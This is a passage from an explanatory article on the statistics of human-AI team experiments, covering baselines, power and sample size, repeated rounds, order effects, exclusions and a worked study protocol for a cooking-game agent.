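| Laidlaw and colleagues: Minecraft assistant | Person alone, another AI, human expert | 16 | One house per condition | Block actions, helpfulness | Blocks placed and broken |
| Siu and colleagues (2021): Hanabi agent | Rule-based agent | 29 | Three games per agent | Team score, ratings | Rated workload |
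| Lin and colleagues: GPT-3 | Human pairs, GPT-3 with itself | 13 | 77 conversations in all | Value of the agreed plan | Length of conversation |
| Becker and colleagues: coding tools | Same developers without AI | 16 | 246 tasks of about two hours | Time per task | Time per task |
| Google: Gemini tutor | Classes taught as usual | 1,763 | Half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Maths test | Hours of use |

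Only the Minecraft and programming studies had the same people do the same kind of work alone and also measured what it cost them.

### Four baselines, four answers

The invented cook from the start averages 60 points alone and 120 with the agent, which averages 110 alone. If two people average 140 together, and a person with an older agent averages 100, then the team with the new agent scores 60 more than the person alone, 10 more than the agent alone, 20 more than the team with the older agent, and 20 less than two people. A paper could truthfully report any one of these differences, and each would give readers a different impression of the same agent.

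Human pairs are a fair baseline only if they play under the same conditions as the human-AI pairs. In the 2019 study, Carroll and colleagues scored human pairs on the first 400 timesteps of recordings that ran for about 1,200. Those pairs had no reason to rush out a last soup at timestep 400, though the researchers expected this to matter little. The recordings also came from a separate round of data collection. The evidence that people sometimes did better with the clone-trained agent than with each other is therefore weaker than the evidence comparing the agents, which all came from one experiment. In the Minecraft study, the same participants built with the human expert and with the AIs, so that comparison doesn't have this problem.

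The strictest test compares the team with the person or the AI, whichever does better alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams beat people alone but failed this test on average. When people were better than the AI, the team did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. People classified birds with 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. The AI improved people's accuracy more on hotel reviews (14 points) than on birds (9 points), but only on birds did the team do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro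 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

The strict baseline, which is the higher of the person's and the AI's average scores when working alone, is slightly unfair to teams in small studies because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. If a person and an AI both truly average 100 points, and each measured average has a standard error of 8, the higher of the two will be about 104.5 on average. A team that truly averages 104 would then seem to add nothing.

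*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By late October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because more than 90% of the comparisons had no AI-alone condition. The estimated shortfall is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier review, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

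The old pattern has therefore persisted through the change from mostly traditional AI to generative AI, at least in peer-reviewed experiments, which lag behind the newest models. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors probably remain. In an exploratory analysis, teams did better against both baselines when the person and the AI divided the work. The 2024 review had found no significant effect of doing so, but very few of its experiments tried it.

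Testing the AI alone can't replace testing it with people, because two models can differ much more in their solo scores than in how much they help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B was far behind GPT-4o when each worked alone, but with people it raised performance by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for GPT-4o.

### How many people?

A study's power is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives 80% as the generally accepted minimum. If each person contributes one score per agent and the researchers use a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For 80% of studies to reach significance, the true difference must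 be about 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. The sample sizes are calculated from the square of this total, which is about 7.85.

If each person works with only one of two agents (a between-participant design), then

people per group ≈ 2 × 7.85 ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. If everyone works with both agents (a within-participant design), then

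people in total ≈ 7.85 ÷ dz²

where dz is the average of each person's own difference between the agents, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When scores are equally spread out with both agents, the two measures are related by

dz = d ÷ √(2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between people's scores with one agent and their scores with the other. It is high when people who do well with one agent also do well with the other.

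If the 2019 study had three equal groups, each had 20 people, enough to detect a d of about 0.89. With a standard deviation of 30 points, that is a difference of 27 points, or more than one soup per round. The 16 people in the Minecraft study were enough to detect a dz of about 0.70. Both effect sizes are a little too low, because a small study also has to estimate the standard deviation from its own data, and the corrected values are closer to 0.91 and 0.75. For a dz of 0.4, the formula gives 50 people, while *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives 52.

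Pairing, where each person plays with both agents, can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. To detect a d of 0.5, a study with two separate groups needs 126 people. A paired study needs 63 when ρ is 0, because each person supplies two scores. It needs 32 when ρ is 0.5 and about 13 when ρ is 0.8, because subtracting one score from the other also removes differences in skill. Pairing should therefore help most in a game like Overcooked, where beginners and experts score very differently. It helps less in Hanabi, where much of the score depends on the shuffle. Paired results can also be misleading when working with one agent changes how people work with the next.

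Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Brysbaert points out that with 20 people in a within-participant design, only a measured effect size (dz) above 0.47 will be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant result from a study of that size overstates it by more than half. In the Minecraft study, the one-sided test on 16 people required a dz of at least 0.44. The reduction in block actions was significant, so it must have been at least that large in the sample.

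### Many rounds from one person

Researchers can get more data by having each person play more rounds, but ten rounds from one player provide less information than one round from each of ten players, because someone who is quick with the keys will be quick in every round.

The 2019 analysis, which reported F(2,224) = 6.49, treated each round as if it came from a different person. The 224 is the error degrees of freedom, the number of rounds minus the number of quantities the statistical model estimated. Using one average score per person, 60 people in three groups would leave 60 − 3 = 57 error degrees of freedom. The model adjusted for the kitchen and for "player index", which probably means the cook the person controlled. Neither adjustment accounts for one person playing several rounds.

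Treating rounds as people understates the variance of each group's average by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of rounds per person and r is the correlation between rounds by the same person, after allowing for the kitchen. The 2019 analysis used about 230 rounds, or roughly four per person. If r was 0.2, the factor is 1.6, F falls to about 4.1, and with 57 degrees of freedom p is about .02. If r was 0.5, the factor is 2.5, F falls to 2.6, and p is about .08. The main result of the study therefore depends on how consistent its players were from one kitchen to the next.

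The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite error. The same people played with all six agents, but the researchers compared the scores with unpaired tests, as though a different group had played with each agent. (They used paired tests for the ratings.) An unpaired test counts differences in skill between players as noise, which makes the standard error 41% too large if ρ is 0.5. The significant leads that the study reports are probably more reliable than the tests suggest, and the tests may have missed some real differences.

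The simplest remedy is to average each person's rounds with each agent and analyse the averages. A mixed model, which estimates variation between people and between rounds separately, solves the same problem when some people have missing rounds.

### Practice, order and time together

The Minecraft study balanced the order of conditions, and Li and colleagues randomised it. Both methods cancel the ordinary effect of practice, but not the effect of what people learn from one partner about working with another.

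Suppose people score 100 with agent A and 90 with agent B when they play with that agent first, and practice adds 10 points to whichever comes second. Agent A also teaches people to pass onions across the counter, and continuing to do so adds another 16 points to their score with B. Half the participants play in each order. Agent A averages (100 + 110) ÷ 2 = 105, and B averages (90 + 116) ÷ 2 = 103, so A's lead falls from 10 points to 2 even though the order is balanced. Comparing only the scores from each person's first agent would recover the 10-point lead, but would lose the benefit of pairing each participant's two scores.

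The length of the session can also reverse a ranking. In the Coordination Ring example with two invented agents, suppose the rigid agent's team makes two soups per 400 timesteps until the person learns which way the agent goes, and eight per 400 afterwards. The flexible agent's team makes six per 400 throughout. If learning takes 150 timesteps, the rigid agent's team averages 1.75 soups in a 200-timestep round, and the flexible agent's team averages 3. Over 800 timesteps, the rigid agent's team makes 13.75 and the flexible agent's team makes 12. A short test is therefore right for a partner people will meet once, but a partner they will work with every day should be tested over a long session.

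Most studies of AI advice give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its advice and people also got feedback, teams tended to do better than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations.

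None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain this gap. The gap is still a reason to doubt that the average shortfall is a fixed property of human-AI teams. Cooking games show players their score as they play, but a player who scores 80 can't tell from the score whether another way of working with the same agent would have earned 120.

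### Who gets left out

Removing the uncooperative rounds in the 2019 study made one comparison significant. Exclusions are more likely to mislead when the agent causes the behaviour that leads to them. Suppose that people score 100 when they try and 20 when they give up, and that 5 of 20 people give up on agent A but only 1 of 20 on agent B. With everyone included, A averages 80 and B averages 96. If the researchers exclude those who gave up, both average 100, which hides the most important difference between the agents.

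The 2019 exclusions were fairly even across agents, so they don't show this pattern. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li and colleagues excluded 18 of 148 participants for problems such as incomplete answers or giving zero for everything. The scale started at 1, so a zero may have meant a skipped question, or it may have meant that the participant strongly disliked both agents. Keeping those participants' game scores, even if their questionnaires were discarded, would have avoided the problem.

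### One method, several agents

Because training runs of the same method can differ, a study that tests one agent from each method can't tell whether the better method won or the luckier run. The uncertainty about a method's average score is roughly

√(variance between runs ÷ number of runs + variance between people ÷ number of people)

Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs and 30 points between people. If 48 people all play with the agent from a single run, the average score has a standard error of about 10.9 points. Testing a thousand people would reduce it only to 10.0, while dividing the 48 people among eight runs reduces it to 5.6. Zhang and colleagues used eight runs and drew each participant's agent from them at random. Testing one run is enough if the question is only whether that particular agent is fit to release.

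### A protocol for a new cooking agent

Suppose a group has a new training method for Counter Circuit and wants to know whether its agents help beginners make soup. The numbers below are invented, but the steps would work for most short joint tasks.

1. Screen in simulation. Train eight agents with the new method and eight with the strongest existing one. Pair them with their copies, with each other, with a human proxy, and with scripted partners that leave onions on the table, walk the wrong way round or stop moving. Also run each agent with the second cook absent, which gives the AI-alone baseline without any volunteers. Reject a method whose agents keep getting stuck, but don't use small differences in these scores to choose a winner.

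2. Run a pilot with about ten people. Use it to check the instructions, the agents' speed and how long people take to learn the controls. Don't use it to estimate how much the agent helps: Brysbaert shows that studies of about 20 people on a single question have produced effects from −1.5 to 2.5. Leave the pilot data out of the final analysis.

3. Choose the sample size from the smallest difference that matters. Here that is one soup, or 20 points a round. If people's differences between conditions have a standard deviation of 40 points, dz is 0.5. There are two main comparisons, with playing alone and with the existing method, so each gets a 2.5% significance level instead of 5%. This raises 7.85 to about 9.5 and the sample to 38, or about 41 after the small-sample correction. Recruit 48. The three conditions have six possible orders, so eight people can play in each order, one with each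 training run.

4. Let people practise alone until they can deliver a soup without help. Then have them play four rounds in each condition, removing the second cook completely when they play alone, since a motionless one would block the way. Twelve one-minute rounds, with breaks and questions, should take about half an hour. Don't tell participants which agent is which.

5. Fix the measures in advance and publish the plan before the first participant starts. The main measure is the average team score over the four rounds. The plan also lists the person's own moves and interactions per round, time spent blocked, useful and harmful actions by the agent, and the share of onions left for the agent that it ignores. Ask people before they start whether they have a preferred way of working, and afterwards which partner they would choose for one more round. Report the first and fourth rounds separately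 to show how much people had to adapt.

6. Write the exclusion rules into the same plan. Drop a round if the connection fails, but keep people who give up, wander off or test the agent. If someone has to judge a recording, hide which agent is playing. Publish the result with every usable round as well.

7. Average each person's four rounds in each condition and test the 48 differences. The study has 576 rounds, but the test has 47 degrees of freedom. Then average the results by training run to see whether one or two bad agents account for a difference.

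Suppose people average 80 points alone, 98 with the existing agents and 104 with the new ones, and the new agents average 95 by themselves. The gain over playing alone is 24 points, with a 97.5% confidence interval of about 11 to 37. The lead over the existing agents is 6 points, with an interval of about −7 to 19, so the trial can't show which method is better, though a lead as large as one soup is unlikely. The person adds only about 9 points to what the agent scores alone. If people's actions fall from 300 a round to 250, the new agents reduce beginners' work as well as raising their score. If the actions rise to 350, beginners are making more soup but working harder, and their choice of partner for the extra round gives some idea of whether they think the extra soup is worth the effort.
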